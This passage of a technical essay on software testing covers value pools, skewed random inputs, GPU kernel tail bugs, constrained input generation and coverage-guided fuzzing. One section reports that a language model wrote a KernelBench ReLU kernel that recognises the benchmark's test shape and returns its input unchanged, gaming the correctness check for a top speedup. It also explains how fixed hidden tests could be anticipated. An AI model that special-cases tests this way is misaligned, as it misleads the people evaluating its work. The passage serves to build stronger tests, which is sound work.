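A larger pool can make some errors harder to find. The multiplication error needs a particular value of m and a particular factor, so the chance of triggering it falls with the square of the pool's size. If a tester made the pool ten times larger by adding irrelevant constants, only about one test in 235,000 would find the error. Trying every combination also becomes impractical as the number of arguments grows. With 97 values and a billion tests a second, six arguments take 14 minutes and eight take three months.

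Finally, the tester should discard any combination of pool values that the input contract rules out, or report it separately.

### Mining constants automatically

Several test generators now build part of the pool themselves. Hypothesis, a widely used Python library, generates inputs to test properties a programmer writes, such as "these two functions return the same value". According to its *Changelog*, since version 6.131.1 (April 2025) it has looked for constants in the program's source and sometimes used them as inputs. Since January 2026 it has also generated powers of two more often. For text, it occasionally picks from a list of troublesome strings such as "Infinity", "None" and "FALSE".

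Later versions of Hypothesis save time by skipping large files and files with many constants when collecting constants to use as test inputs. Testers would especially want this feature for a long file full of special cases, so they should check whether that file's constants appear among the inputs and add any important missing ones by hand.

Randoop, which writes tests for Java classes, takes arguments only from a built-in list of seed values or from the results of earlier calls, and doesn't generate random numbers or strings. The user can add seed values, and Randoop can also extract constants from a class's bytecode, the compiled form of a Java program.

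Ma, Artho and colleagues (2015) found in *GRT* that Randoop's starting values often failed to satisfy a program's conditions. One of their examples branches on whether a character is `@`, `:`, `%` or one of several others, and Randoop reached none of those branches. Their tool, built on Randoop, collects the constants that instructions use and computes simple combinations of them. If a program contains `60 * 60 * 24`, the tool adds 86,400 to its starting values, even though that number doesn't appear in the source.

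GRT also varies each number it selects, using a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 30. About two thirds of the results are within 30 of the original, so the tool often tries values near a boundary. But it produces a particular neighbour, such as c + 1, only about 1.3% of the time if it rounds to whole numbers. Adding c − 1 and c + 1 to the pool explicitly is a more efficient way to find boundary errors.

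Ma and colleagues also noticed that irrelevant constants hinder test generation. GRT supplies a constant mainly to methods of the class that contains it, but also makes it available to the whole program, weighted by how often it occurs. With 60 seconds per class, GRT reached 60.3% of branches on average across 32 projects, compared with 42.6% for Randoop. GRT has five other components, so constant mining accounts for only part of the difference.

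*Seeding strategies in search-based unit test generation* (Rojas, Fraser and Arcuri, 2016) gives a more direct measurement for EvoSuite, another Java test generator. The study varied the probability that EvoSuite would take a value from its pool of constants instead of choosing one at random. On a sample of 100 classes, EvoSuite reached 71.55% of branches without the pool and 72.73% when it used the pool half the time. The other nonzero probabilities gave between 72.4% and 72.7%, so the exact probability made little difference as long as it was above zero.

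The average gain is only about one percentage point, partly because many of the classes have no guard on an unusual constant and EvoSuite already searches for values that bring a condition closer to being true. Coverage also counts a branch that runs one time in a billion the same as any other. The extra branches may be the important ones for a tester looking for errors behind narrow guards.

Rojas and colleagues also collect values while the program runs, which they call *dynamic seeding*. Suppose the code compares an argument x with a number y that it calculated from other inputs. The source doesn't contain y, but EvoSuite can record it when the comparison runs and try it as x in a later test. It can also record a string that the program has joined from several pieces. If the program checks a string against a pattern, such as the format of an email address, EvoSuite generates a string that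 fits the pattern. The program must reach the comparison or check first, so EvoSuite can't collect values from a guard nested inside another narrow guard until a test passes the outer one.

### Random numbers with unusual bit patterns

A value pool is less suitable for code that works on very long numbers, since it can hold only a tiny fraction of the interesting values. Cryptographic libraries store a 256-bit number as several machine words, often of 64 bits each. When the code adds 1 to a word of all ones, the word becomes zero and a carry passes to the next word. Only one in 2⁶⁴ uniformly random 64-bit words is all ones, so tests with random numbers hardly ever exercise these long carries.

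One solution is to generate random numbers in which long runs of ones and zeros are common. The tests for libsecp256k1, the library that Bitcoin uses for its signatures, take this approach. The library's current generator, in Bitcoin Core's *testrand_impl.h*, repeatedly chooses a run length between 1 and 64 bits, about 17 on average, and fills the run with either zeros or ones. The values are still random, and there are far too many possible results to list.

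This distribution also suits the multiplication example, because M, read from the lowest bit, is a run of 31 ones followed by a zero. If a tester fills a 32-bit integer in that order, M appears roughly once in 160 draws instead of once in 4.3 billion.

The library's tests exposed a bug in OpenSSL, which was serving as a reference. Greg Maxwell, one of the developers, explained in *libsecp256k1 testing* (2015) that the team compared its own functions with OpenSSL's on ordinary random numbers and on specially constructed ones, and that OpenSSL's function for squaring a large number returned a wrong result. Pieter Wuille, the library's main author, reported the bug in November 2014, and it received the identifier CVE-2014-3570.

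According to the advisory by OpenSSL (2015), squaring a random number on the affected 64-bit platforms gives a wrong result with probability 1 in 2¹²⁸. At a billion tests a second, finding one would take about 10²² years on average. Fuzzing Project's *Fuzzing Math* concludes that random testing could effectively never find the bug, which is correct for uniform inputs. But Maxwell says that the tests that found it used random numbers formed to explore a class of rare corner cases, and that nobody was auditing OpenSSL's code at the time.

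Maxwell had already used the technique while developing the Opus audio codec, so it is not limited to cryptography. The OpenSSL case shows that a skewed distribution can find an error that is too rare to find in practice with a uniform one, even when the testers don't know where the error is. They did, however, know something about how such code fails. A generator that favours long runs of identical bits would do little to help test a guard on 1,000,000,007, whose bits have no such runs.

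### Sizes and shapes in GPU kernels

For code that processes arrays, array sizes can matter more than the values in them. A GPU kernel typically divides a row into blocks of a fixed length. If the row doesn't fill its last block, the kernel has to ignore the unused positions. Programmers call this partly filled block the *tail*. The code that handles it is a special case that never takes effect if every test row fills its blocks exactly.

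Softmax, for example, turns a list of numbers into proportions by replacing each number x with eˣ and dividing the results by their sum. A kernel can safely fill unused positions in a block with −∞, which adds nothing to the sum because e to the power −∞ is 0. If it fills them with 0 instead, each one adds 1, since e⁰ is 1. For a row of three zeros in a block of four, the right answer is 1/3 for each number, but the extra position raises the sum from 3 to 4, so the faulty kernel returns 1/4. A row of 256 numbers in a block of 256 leaves no unused positions, so the same kernel returns the correct answer.

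Sarkar planted two softmax bugs of this kind, along with others, to compare seven ways of choosing test inputs. The experiment used 26 GPU operations, of which 16 were correct and 10 contained a planted bug. Each strategy tested every operation eight times, for a total of 1,456 tests on one graphics card. Sarkar reports *recall*, the percentage of tests on faulty operations that failed, and false alarms, the percentage of tests on correct operations that failed:

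| Strategy | Difference from the default | Recall | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial values | Zeros, tiny numbers, huge numbers, infinities and NaNs | 99% | 94% |
| NaN injection | 5% of the numbers replaced by NaN, infinity or 0 | 94% | 73% |
| Boundary shapes | Row lengths of 1, 3 and 7 | 78% | 0% |
| 32-bit only | One number format | 74% | 0% |
| 16-bit only | One number format | 74% | 2% |
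| Default | Mixed sizes and formats, values from −10 to 10 | 71% | 0% |
| Regular shapes | Row lengths of 128, 256 and 512 | 64% | 0% |

The results are clearest for the two softmax bugs, which regular shapes never caught. Boundary shapes caught one in all eight tests and the other in five. There were only a few tests of each bug, but the lack of detections with regular shapes is convincing because rows of 128, 256 or 512 leave no tail, so more tests at those sizes would not have helped.

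Boundary shapes don't guarantee a visible error either. If the block length is the next power of two, a row of length 1 has no tail. If a row contains a 10, the sum is at least e¹⁰, or about 22,000, so adding 1 changes the proportions very little. Either case could explain why three of the eight tests didn't catch the second bug.

Overall, boundary shapes caught only five more failures in 80 tests than the default mix, a difference small enough to be chance. They did worse on a faulty attention kernel, catching the error in 25% of tests, compared with 50% for the default mix. Attention is an operation in language models that compares vectors of length D. The kernel should have divided each score by √D, but Sarkar left the division out. Dividing by √D has no effect when D is 1, so very small sizes can hide the error. A tester should therefore use boundary sizes in addition to ordinary ones.

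The 99% recall for adversarial values doesn't show how many of the planted bugs those values exposed. Sarkar's checker reported a failure whenever the output contained a NaN, even if the reference returned the same NaN for the same input. A correct kernel that received a NaN and passed it on therefore failed, which produced most of the false alarms. The same rule can fail a faulty kernel for a reason unrelated to its bug, and Sarkar acknowledges that the experiment cannot separate such failures from those the bug caused. Treating matching NaNs as equal, and reporting only the positions where candidate and reference disagree, would solve the problem.

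Until the checker does this, Sarkar recommends using boundary shapes for automatic pass-or-fail decisions and adversarial values for kernels that a person will review. That makes sense as a temporary rule, but with a corrected checker there would be no reason to exclude extreme values from the automatic tests if the input contract allows them.

Each planted bug follows a mistake language models are known to make when writing kernels, but none came from a machine-written kernel. The percentages therefore measure how well each strategy detects these ten bugs, not how often real kernels contain such bugs or how many a tester would catch.

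A companion experiment in *The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* (Sarkar, 2026) used 24 of the operations, nine of them faulty. All nine passed a typical correctness check with one fixed shape and a loose tolerance. Sarkar then tested the operations with sizes such as 1, 3, 7, 256 and 1,025, a reference that calculates in 64-bit precision, and a separate tolerance for each operation and number format. All nine faulty operations failed at least once, and the 15 correct ones passed. The fixed check had missed some of the bugs because of its tolerance rather than its shape. A missing factor of 0.5, for example, affects almost every shape, but the resulting error was smaller than the tolerance.

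### Where value pools fail

A pool works when the value that satisfies a guard is close to a constant in the source or to a generally unusual number. Some guards require a value that is close to neither. For example, the guard `3 * a + 7 == 1000` contains the constants 3, 7 and 1000, but it is true only when `a` is 331. Dynamic seeding doesn't help, because it records 1000 and the current value of the left side, neither of which is the required input. A person can solve this equation by hand, and symbolic execution can pass harder ones to a solver.

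Relations among many inputs are also hard to satisfy with random draws. A pool makes a single match such as `a == b` frequent enough, but a symmetric 10 × 10 matrix needs 45 matches at once. Even if the pool held only two values, a random matrix would be symmetric about once in 35 trillion draws. The tester has to build in the symmetry by copying one half of the matrix across the diagonal.

The relation can also involve numbers that the tester doesn't control. Valsorda (2018), in *Squeezing A Key Through A Carry Bit*, analysed a routine that subtracts b from a modulo a 256-bit prime p. The result was wrong when a was at least b but less than b + 2²⁵⁶ − p, which happens for about one random pair in 2³². A tester who can call the subtraction directly can trigger the bug by setting a to b or b + 1. But the routine is an internal step of a longer calculation. A tester who can call only the outer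 function doesn't choose a and b, so special values in its arguments help only if the earlier steps happen to bring a and b that close together.

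## Keeping the guard true while varying everything else

After listing the guards, a tester needs more than one input for each branch. In the multiplication routine, the input a = 5, b = 7, m = M runs the special case without exposing the error, because both programs return 35. One passing test of a branch rules out, with 95% confidence, only failure rates above 95% in that branch.

Tests can run every branch of a program and still miss many errors, as happened with SQLite, a database engine built into most phones and web browsers. According to the project's testing page, its tests take every branch of the core code in both directions. Rigger and Su (2020), in *Detecting Optimization Bugs in Database Engines via Non-Optimizing Reference Engine Construction*, still found 71 bugs in the core during a five-month campaign, though some of their SQLite bugs were in unreleased features.

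The special case therefore needs as many varied inputs as the general code, so the tester keeps the guard true and varies everything else. In the example, fixing m at M and drawing a and b at random cuts the average number of tests needed to expose the error from 2⁶² to about 2³⁰. If a and b come from the pool of 97 boundary values instead, about one test in 25 exposes it.

### Constructing inputs that satisfy a guard

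The tester can satisfy some guards, such as `m == M`, by assigning the required value. Others need a short construction. For `a == b`, the generator draws `a` and copies it into `b`. For a row length divisible by 256, it draws a whole number and multiplies it by 256.

*Rejection sampling* needs no construction. The generator draws ordinary inputs, evaluates the guard on each, and discards those that make it false. The accepted inputs have the same distribution as ordinary inputs that satisfy the guard. If the guard is true with probability p, each accepted input takes 1/p draws on average. For `a < 1000` with a uniform 32-bit integer, that is 4.3 million draws. A thousand tests would need 4.3 billion draws, which is feasible because neither program has to run on the rejected inputs. Finding symmetric 4 × 4 matrices of 32-bit integers this way would be infeasible.

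According to *An Efficient and Uniform CSP Solution Generator Generator* (2026), property-based testing tools in the style of QuickCheck generally use rejection sampling when inputs must meet a condition: they generate inputs and discard those that fail it. *Underpinning Property-Based Testing* (2026) notes that valid inputs are often extremely rare, like correctly typed programs among all possible texts. In such cases, testers write generators that produce valid inputs directly.

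A way of constructing inputs can always satisfy the guard and still miss most of the inputs that satisfy it. Setting a and b to 0 makes `a == b` true, but tests only one of 4.3 billion matching pairs. *The Search for Constrained Random Generators* (2025) states the goal as sampling from "all and only" the values that satisfy the condition.

The distribution of the generated inputs matters too. Suppose a special case handles sorted lists, and the generator builds a list of ten numbers between 0 and 1 by drawing each one uniformly between the previous number and 1. The gap to 1 halves on average at each step, so the last number is typically within about a thousandth of 1. Drawing ten independent numbers and then sorting them avoids this crowding. Apart from the treatment of ties, it gives the same distribution as rejection sampling, without rejecting millions of lists.

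The two methods also work together. If a guard requires a sorted list with an even sum, the generator can sort a list of random integers and reject it if the sum is odd. This takes about two attempts per test. In general, it makes sense to construct the rare condition and use rejection for the common one.

A person has to work out such combinations case by case. *Complexity Theory of Randomised Testing* (Yu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) proves that, under standard assumptions, no library can build efficient generators for all conditions containing "and" or "not" by combining generators for their parts. It also shows that every efficient generator works, in a sense, by choosing a solution first and building the input around it. For a guard such as `a * b == c`, the generator would draw a and b and then compute c, instead of drawing c and looking for factors.

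### Dividing the tests among branches

Suppose a candidate has four branches, one of which handles only one call in 100,000 in ordinary use. If a tester divides a million tests in proportion to use, that branch gets about ten, too few to rule out even a 25% failure rate. Dividing the tests equally gives each branch 250,000, enough to rule out failure rates above 12 in a million.

Testing each branch equally often doesn't resemble ordinary use, so the raw failure count doesn't estimate how often users will see an error. To estimate that, the tester multiplies each branch's failure rate by its share of ordinary calls and adds the results. If the rare branch handles one in 100,000 ordinary calls and fails 1% of the time, and the other branches never fail, users see an error in one call in 10 million.

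Guards inside a special case, such as `x > M` in the multiplication routine, need their own share of the tests. Guards can also interact, so their combinations need testing too. Ten independent guards have 1,024 combinations of true and false, so a million tests allow nearly 1,000 for each. Thirty guards have more than a billion combinations, too many for a million tests to cover, so the tester can instead hold one guard true at a time and let the others vary.

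Some tests should remain unrestricted, in case the tester has overlooked or misread a guard. If half the tests have m fixed at M and the rest are unrestricted, the mean wait for the multiplication error only doubles.

### Switching a special case on and off

A tester who can edit the candidate can also add a switch to the guard:

```c
if (use_special && m == M) {
```

With a = M, b = 1 and m = M, the routine returns M when the special case is switched on and 0 when it is off. This difference shows that the fault is in the special case. If no trusted reference exists, the candidate with its special case off can serve as one. But the two versions share the rest of their code, so if the programmer had forgotten to compute the product in 64 bits, both would reduce the same truncated number and usually agree on a wrong answer. Switching the special case off also doesn't help find inputs that reveal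 faults, so the tester still has to vary a and b.

SQLite's developers use this method on a large scale. They run an entire test suite twice, once with query optimisations on and once with them off, and check that the output is the same. Some tests should fail with the optimisations off because they measure the work saved, for instance by counting disk accesses. In *Assertion failure when enable/disable optimizations*, Liu (2023) reported a bug that this kind of comparison exposes. A short series of SQL statements made SQLite stop at a failed internal check with all optimisations on, but ran normally with them off.

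Compiler testers do the same with optimisation settings. *Differential Testing of a Verification Framework for Compiler Optimizations (Experience Paper)* (2022) mentions a project that found 17 bugs in GCC and LLVM this way. Just-in-time compilers, which translate frequently used parts of a program into machine code while it runs, also have guards and fallbacks. *Directed Test Program Generation for JIT Compiler Bug Localization* (2023) explains that the machine code checks the assumptions behind its optimisations, such as variable types, and returns to slower interpreted code if one fails. The program should behave the same with compilation on or off.

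Most database optimisations cannot be turned off. Rigger and Su got around this by rewriting each query so that the database had little to optimise. The original query selects the records that meet a condition, which lets the database use an index to skip some records. The rewritten query makes the database evaluate the condition on every record. The number of records from the first query should equal the number of "true" results from the second.

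In one test, a table held the single record −1, and the query asked for records beginning with a minus sign. SQLite's optimised search returned nothing, but a rewritten version of the query correctly evaluated the condition as true for −1. Comparing optimised and rewritten queries in this way revealed 51 optimisation bugs across four database systems.

### False alarms from forcing a branch

The tester can also remove the guard and run the special case on every input, but this may produce differences that aren't errors. If the multiplication routine used its special case for a = 7, b = 8 and m = 10, it would return 56 instead of 6. The folding method is only meant for m = M, so this result doesn't show whether the candidate is correct.

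Peng, Shoshitaishvili and Payer faced this problem in *T-Fuzz*, a tool that removes checks its random inputs fail to pass. Some checks are safe to remove. For example, a tester can remove a check that a file's checksum is correct, find a crash in the code behind it, and then correct the file's checksum to reproduce the crash in the original program. Other checks, such as one that a data packet is long enough to read, prevent errors, and removing them creates bugs that the original program doesn't have.

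T-Fuzz removes checks from the program it tests, so it tries to confirm each crash against the original. It found bugs in 166 of 296 test programs, compared with 105 for AFL, a standard fuzzer that leaves the checks in place. The confirmation step wrongly discarded between 6% and 30% of the real bugs.

Forcing a branch is much safer when the guard only chooses the faster of two valid methods. *Detecting DBMS Bugs with Context-Sensitive Instantiation and Multi-Plan Execution* (2023) describes Kangaroo, a tool that makes a database run every plan it considers for a query, instead of only the one it estimates to be fastest. For one query, SQLite had four plans, and the fourth returned a record when the others returned none. SQLite would not have chosen it for that query, but would have for a slightly different one. Almost all the bugs Kangaroo finds this way can occur in practice.

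If a guard's purpose is unclear, the tester should force the special case only on inputs that satisfy the guard. The tester needs to confirm in the unmodified candidate any difference found on other inputs.

### A ReLU kernel with a shortcut for one shape

*KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, July 2026) describes a kernel that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 wrote for KernelBench, a benchmark of 250 kernel-writing problems that scores each solution on correctness and on speed relative to PyTorch. The kernel's error appears only if the tester keeps the guard true and changes the other properties of the input.

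The problem was to compute ReLU, a common neural network operation that replaces negative numbers with 0 and leaves all others unchanged. KernelBench tests it on a tensor (an array of numbers) with 4,096 rows and 393,216 columns of random values between 0 and 1. None of these values is negative, so the correct output is identical to the input.

GPT-5.5's code checks whether the input has exactly that shape. If it does, the code returns the input unchanged, and otherwise it runs a correct ReLU kernel. The prompt had included the function that generates the test inputs, so the model had both the shape and the range of values. The code passed the correctness check, and because it did no computation on the test inputs, it scored a 374-fold speedup, the highest in the benchmark.

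| Shape of the input | Values | Code that runs | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 × 393,216 | None negative | Shortcut | Correct |
| 4,096 × 393,216 | Some negative | Shortcut | **Wrong** |
| Any other | None negative | ReLU kernel | Correct |
| Any other | Some negative | ReLU kernel | Correct |

More random inputs from the benchmark's generator would never expose the error, because the generator never produces negative numbers. Varying the shape also misses it, since every test then runs the fallback, which is correct, though this does help catch kernels that work for only one size. A test that keeps the shape and negates the values exposes the error. The output should be all zeros, but the shortcut returns numbers as low as about −1.

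A new input distribution catches such code if the tester keeps the original shape, and Zhang and colleagues' own tests work this way. They say that earlier efforts to strengthen KernelBench could not catch it because those efforts varied shapes or distributions, but this explanation is right only about shapes.

### The hidden tests and their results

KernelBench-Verified runs each kernel on four versions of the original inputs, which the model doesn't see when it writes the code:

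| Change to the values | Errors it is meant to reveal |
|---|---|
| None | Basic errors |
| Multiply by 3 | Overflow, and rounding errors that grow with larger values |
| Multiply by 0.01 | Underflow, and division by very small numbers |
| Multiply by −1 | Code that is correct only for positive values |

The shapes stay the same, as do integers and zeros. A kernel that fails on any version counts as incorrect.

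Seven language models each wrote five kernels for each of 250 problems. The paper's two main changes were hidden tests and a faster PyTorch baseline. The hidden tests alone affected the results for 29 problems (11.6%), and both changes affected another six, so the hidden tests affected 35 problems (14%) in total.

These are percentages of problems, not kernels. A problem counts if at least one of the seven models produced a kernel that passed the original test but failed a hidden one. Of the 29 problems, 26 involve a single operation, like ReLU. On single-operation problems, adding the hidden tests cut GPT-5.5's average speedup from 1.37 to 1.17.

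Negating the inputs caught the most failures, mainly shortcuts that relied on positive values. Other failures were ordinary numerical mistakes, so the 11.6% doesn't measure how often models exploited the test. For example, one kernel calculated a variance as the mean of the squares minus the square of the mean, which loses precision when the two are nearly equal. Its error was below 0.0001 on the original inputs but reached 0.236 when the values were three times as large.

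### Whether to vary the shape as well

Zhang and colleagues kept the shapes fixed because they consider specialising a kernel for one shape a legitimate optimisation. In their example, a kernel for a layer with 64 channels ran 2.2 times as fast as PyTorch. Its loop always runs 64 times, so the compiler can write out each step in advance and keep intermediate results in the processor's fastest memory. They think testing the kernel on other shapes would measure how well it adapts to new sizes instead of how well the model optimised it. Returning the input unchanged because the test values happen to be positive has no such justification.

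This is a good argument if the input contract allows only one shape. If it allows others, fixed-shape tests leave part of the contract untested. A kernel with a correct special case and a broken fallback would pass all four hidden tests, since none of them runs the fallback. Fixed-shape tests can also miss mistakes like the tail errors that Sarkar planted in softmax kernels.

Changing the shape can also reveal that a speedup doesn't fully carry over to other shapes. *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (2025) reports that kernels tuned on one shape lost some of their speed on other shapes in two simple tasks, but kept it in a more complex task.

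Declaring the permitted shapes in advance makes it possible to specialise code for some shapes and still test the others. *CAKE* (2026) describes a kernel-optimising system in which developers declare the valid shapes before tuning begins. Guards can then assign groups of shapes to specialised versions, with an explicit fallback. On three sets of between 112 and 198 shapes, the resulting kernels were on average 1.4 to 2.1 times as fast as the reference and produced no incorrect outputs. With such a declaration, a tester can vary the values within each specialised shape, then within shapes that use the fallback.

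Varying the values also has a weakness if the changes are always the same, because someone could anticipate them. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this about their four versions. When they later reviewed fast kernels that had passed all four versions, they found four kernels that still relied on shortcuts.

A kernel could pass all four tests of the ReLU problem by checking only the first number. The original values are never negative, so no version of the input mixes positive and negative numbers. The kernel could therefore return the input unchanged if the first number is positive and all zeros if it is negative. Giving each value a random sign would expose this shortcut, and choosing new transformations for every run would make the tests harder to anticipate. The test results also need to stay hidden from the model. Zhang and colleagues warn that a model told which tests its kernel failed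 could adjust the output for those inputs without fixing the underlying fault.

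## Coverage-guided generation

Holding a guard true and varying everything else works only for guards that the tester has found. *Coverage-guided generation* can satisfy some guards that the tester hasn't found. A fuzzer makes small changes to existing inputs, keeps each new input that makes a new part of the program run, and builds later inputs from those it kept.

### The loop step by step

Lemieux and Sen (2017), in *FairFuzz*, describe the loop as AFL carries it out:

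1. The tester supplies one or more *seed inputs*, which form a queue.
2. The fuzzer picks an input from the queue, usually a short and fast one, and changes it. It first works through the input in order, flipping bits, adding small numbers to bytes and writing in special values. It then makes random changes, often several at once, such as overwriting, deleting or copying bytes.
3. The program runs on the changed input. Extra instructions, which AFL adds during compilation, record each jump from one block of code to another and roughly how often it happened.
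4. If the run made a new jump, or repeated a known one a new number of times, the fuzzer adds the input to the queue. Otherwise it discards the input.
5. The fuzzer goes back to step 2 until the tester stops it.

AFL groups the repeat counts by powers of two. Otherwise, every extra pass through a long loop would count as something new.

Fuzzers like AFL detect crashes but not wrong outputs. For a differential test, the tester therefore writes a *driver*, a short program that turns the fuzzer's bytes into arguments, calls the candidate and the reference, and crashes on purpose if their outputs differ. A driver for the multiplication routine could read 12 bytes, four each for a, b and m, and exit without testing if m is 0, which the input contract forbids.

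### Why a 32-bit constant stops the search

AFL would soon satisfy the guard `m == M`, because M is the largest signed 32-bit integer and so is one of the special values in step 2. The guard `m == 1000000007` (0x3b9aca07 in hexadecimal) would be much harder to satisfy. The fallback runs whether three of the four bytes in m are right or none are, so the fuzzer discards both inputs even though the first is closer. It has to guess all 32 bits at once, which takes 2³², or about 4.3 billion, attempts on average.

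A compiler can remove this obstacle by splitting the comparison into bytes:

```c
if ((m >> 24) == 0x3b)
    if (((m >> 16) & 0xff) == 0x9a)
        if (((m >> 8) & 0xff) == 0xca)
            if ((m & 0xff) == 0x07)
                /* special case */
```

The program behaves as before, but each correct byte now makes a new branch run:

| Value of m | One 32-bit comparison | Four one-byte comparisons |
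|---|---|---|
| 0x11223344 | Nothing new | Nothing new |
| 0x3b223344 | Nothing new | New branch, input saved |
| 0x3b9a3344 | Nothing new | New branch, input saved |
| 0x3b9aca44 | Nothing new | New branch, input saved |
| 0x3b9aca07 | Guard true | Guard true |

A random byte is right once in 256 attempts on average, so the four steps take 4 × 256 = 1,024 attempts instead of 256⁴. A real fuzzer needs more because it also has to choose which saved input to change and which byte to change in it. Suppose it starts with one seed and, on each attempt, changes one random byte out of 12 in a randomly chosen saved input. The four steps then take 12 × 256 × (1 + 2 + 3 + 4) = 30,720 attempts on average, about 140,000 times fewer than guessing all four bytes together.

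A developer nicknamed laf-intel announced this technique in *Circumventing Fuzzing Roadblocks with Compiler Transformations* (2016). It is now an option in AFL++, the successor to AFL. According to AFL++'s *laf-intel instrumentation*, the option also rewrites `>=` as a `>` and an `==`, and makes text comparisons and `switch` statements easier to pass. A fuzzer can also reward a partial match by leaving the comparison whole and checking its bytes individually. Lemieux and Sen mention Steelix, a tool that detects when one byte of a wider comparison matches and then tries every value of the bytes next to it.

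AFL++ also has a feature called CmpLog, which records the values the program compares and tries copying them into the input. When the program compares m with 1,000,000,007, the fuzzer finds the bytes of m in the input and overwrites them with the constant. This can take just a few attempts, and according to AFL++'s guide, it is usually the better technique if the program doesn't transform the input before comparing it. Like dynamic seeding, it wouldn't solve `3 * a + 7 == 1000`, because the required input isn't one of the compared values.

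In the multiplication routine, CmpLog could expose the error. With m = M and b = 1, the value x in the faulty comparison `x > M` equals a for any a up to M. The fuzzer would find x in the input, where a is stored, and replace it with M. With b = 7, x usually doesn't appear in the input, so the fuzzer can't make this replacement. A seed with b = 1 is therefore worth including.

### Protecting the bytes that satisfy a guard

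Once an input satisfies a narrow guard, further changes can easily make it fail the guard again. A third of the bytes in the driver's input belong to m, so if the fuzzer overwrites eight randomly chosen bytes, m remains unchanged only about 4% of the time.

Lemieux and Sen's tool, FairFuzz, is a version of AFL that protects such bytes. It counts how many inputs have reached each branch and treats a branch as rare if its count is no higher than a cutoff. The cutoff is the count for the least-reached branch, rounded up to a power of two, so if that count is 17, the cutoff is 32. FairFuzz mutates only inputs that reach a rare branch. For each one, it tries flipping, deleting and inserting a byte at every position, and records the positions where the program still reaches the branch after the change. It makes later changes only at those positions. For an input with m = M, it would leave m alone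 and vary a and b.

Lemieux and Sen compared FairFuzz with three versions of AFL on nine programs, running each fuzzer 20 times for 24 hours. By the end, FairFuzz clearly led in coverage on two programs, and one of the AFL versions led on a third. Coverage was roughly equal on the other six, though FairFuzz often reached that level sooner. In six programs, the protection raised the share of randomly changed inputs that reached the target branch from between 2% and 15% to between 24% and 58%.

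The largest gain was on xmllint, which reads XML files and compares keywords one character at a time, much as split comparisons do. FairFuzz produced the first four characters of the keyword `<!ATTLIST` in 11 of 20 runs, while the other fuzzers did so in one to three. Only one FairFuzz run reached the fifth character.

FairFuzz cannot target a branch that no input has reached, so it doesn't help find the first input that gets past a guard. It also did badly on c++filt, a program that decodes compiler-generated names. The other fuzzers crashed it in at least 85% of runs and FairFuzz in only 25%. Many of the crashing inputs were over 20 kilobytes long, and Lemieux and Sen suspect that their method discourages long inputs.

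### Tracking both programs

A fuzzer that measures only the candidate's coverage can overlook a special case that the candidate lacks. Suppose a candidate treats every year divisible by 4 as a leap year, while the reference correctly excludes years such as 1900. If the fuzzer has already tried 1996, then 1900 adds no coverage in the candidate, because both years take the same path. But 1900 takes a different branch in the reference, so a fuzzer that measures coverage in both programs can detect the new branch and keep the input.

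Adding up the branches covered in the two programs still loses information, as Petsios, Tang and colleagues (2017), in *NEZHA*, show with two programs that check a file's version number. Program A rejects odd versions and then any outside 1 to 7. Program B rejects versions outside 3 to 7 and then odd ones. They disagree about version 2, which only A accepts. Suppose the fuzzer tries 7, 0 and 1, in that order:

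| Version | Program A | Program B | New branch? | New combination? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | Odd | In range, odd | Yes | Yes |
| 0 | Even, out of range | Out of range | Yes | Yes |
| 1 | Odd | Out of range | No | Yes |

A fuzzer that counts branches discards the input 1 because each program has already taken the path it takes on 1. A fuzzer that tracks combinations of paths keeps 1 because the two paths have never occurred together. Adding 1 to this input gives 2, which exposes the difference. The branch-counting fuzzer could still reach 2 from 0, so discarding 1 removes only one of its routes to the error.

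NEZHA keeps an input if it produces a new combination of values across the programs on one of three measures. The first counts the jumps each program makes, including repeats in loops. The second records which jumps each program makes, ignoring repeats. The third records each program's output and requires no access to the code. Petsios and colleagues built NEZHA on an existing fuzzer, libFuzzer, and kept its method of changing inputs so they could compare the kinds of feedback directly.

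They tested six libraries that check the security certificates of websites. They started from 100 sets of 1,000 certificates, on which the libraries showed no disagreements, and ran 100,000 changed certificates from each set. A disagreement means that at least one library accepts a certificate and at least one rejects it, and each different combination of error codes counts once:

| Feedback | Different disagreements found |
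|---|---|
| Combination of outputs | 521 |
| Combination of paths | 491 |
| Total coverage of all six libraries | 400 |
| None | 0 |

This comparison favors output feedback, which searches for new combinations of error codes, because the experiment counts those same combinations. The 23% gain from path feedback is better evidence, since that search doesn't use the codes. Total coverage also found 48 disagreements that both other methods missed, so a tester with enough computers should run more than one kind of search. NEZHA found six times as many disagreements per input as AFL did when Petsios and colleagues used AFL to generate certificates guided by the coverage of a single library.

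They found 778 disagreements across all their experiments, including two ways to hide malware from the scanner ClamAV. In one, an invalid value in a program file's header made ClamAV skip the file, although Linux would still run it.

Output feedback works only if the outputs have neither too little detail nor too much. When Petsios and colleagues limited three of the libraries to 16 error codes, NEZHA found no disagreements. Numerical code has the opposite problem, because almost every input to the multiplication routine gives a new pair of outputs and the fuzzer would keep nearly every input. For a GPU kernel, a tester could instead keep an input whenever the difference between candidate and reference is the largest so far, which would steer the search towards errors above the tolerance.

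### Comparing a set of model-written programs

Several programs that a language model writes for the same task can stand in for a missing reference. DiffCodeGen (He et al., May 2026) uses this idea to choose one of 18 programs. It fuzzes one program for a minute, then runs all 18 on the inputs the fuzzer saved. The distance between two programs is the share of those inputs on which they behave differently. DiffCodeGen divides the programs into two groups by distance and returns the most central program in the larger group.

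He and colleagues tested DiffCodeGen on LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of programming-contest problems, using small models from 2024 and 2025. The share of problems solved rose by between 0.5 and 13.5 percentage points. GPT-4o mini improved the most, from 40.9% to 54.4%, and GPT-5 nano went from 88.5% to 91.2% on the same problems. A rival method has the model write its own test inputs and picks the program that agrees most often with the others. DiffCodeGen solved more problems than this method in six of seven comparisons, but fewer with one 14-billion-parameter model (47.9% against 50.8%). DiffCodeGen was also faster, taking 47 minutes in one comparison where the rival took 2.7 hours.

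These gains come from picking a program that is right more often, which is different from finding rare errors. Two programs that disagree on one input in 1,000 have a distance of only 0.001, so a program with a faulty special case can stay near the centre of the larger group. The fuzzer also measures coverage in only one of the 18 programs, so it gets no feedback from a special case that appears in only one of the others. He and colleagues argue that the choice of program should matter little because all 18 attempt the same task, which is reasonable for the main method but less so for finding these special cases. Running the fuzzer on every program, or tracking combinations as NEZHA does, would address this but take more computation. Neither would help if most of the programs share the same mistake, a weakness that He and colleagues acknowledge.

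### Full branch coverage without the error

Three tests are enough to run every branch of the multiplication routine:
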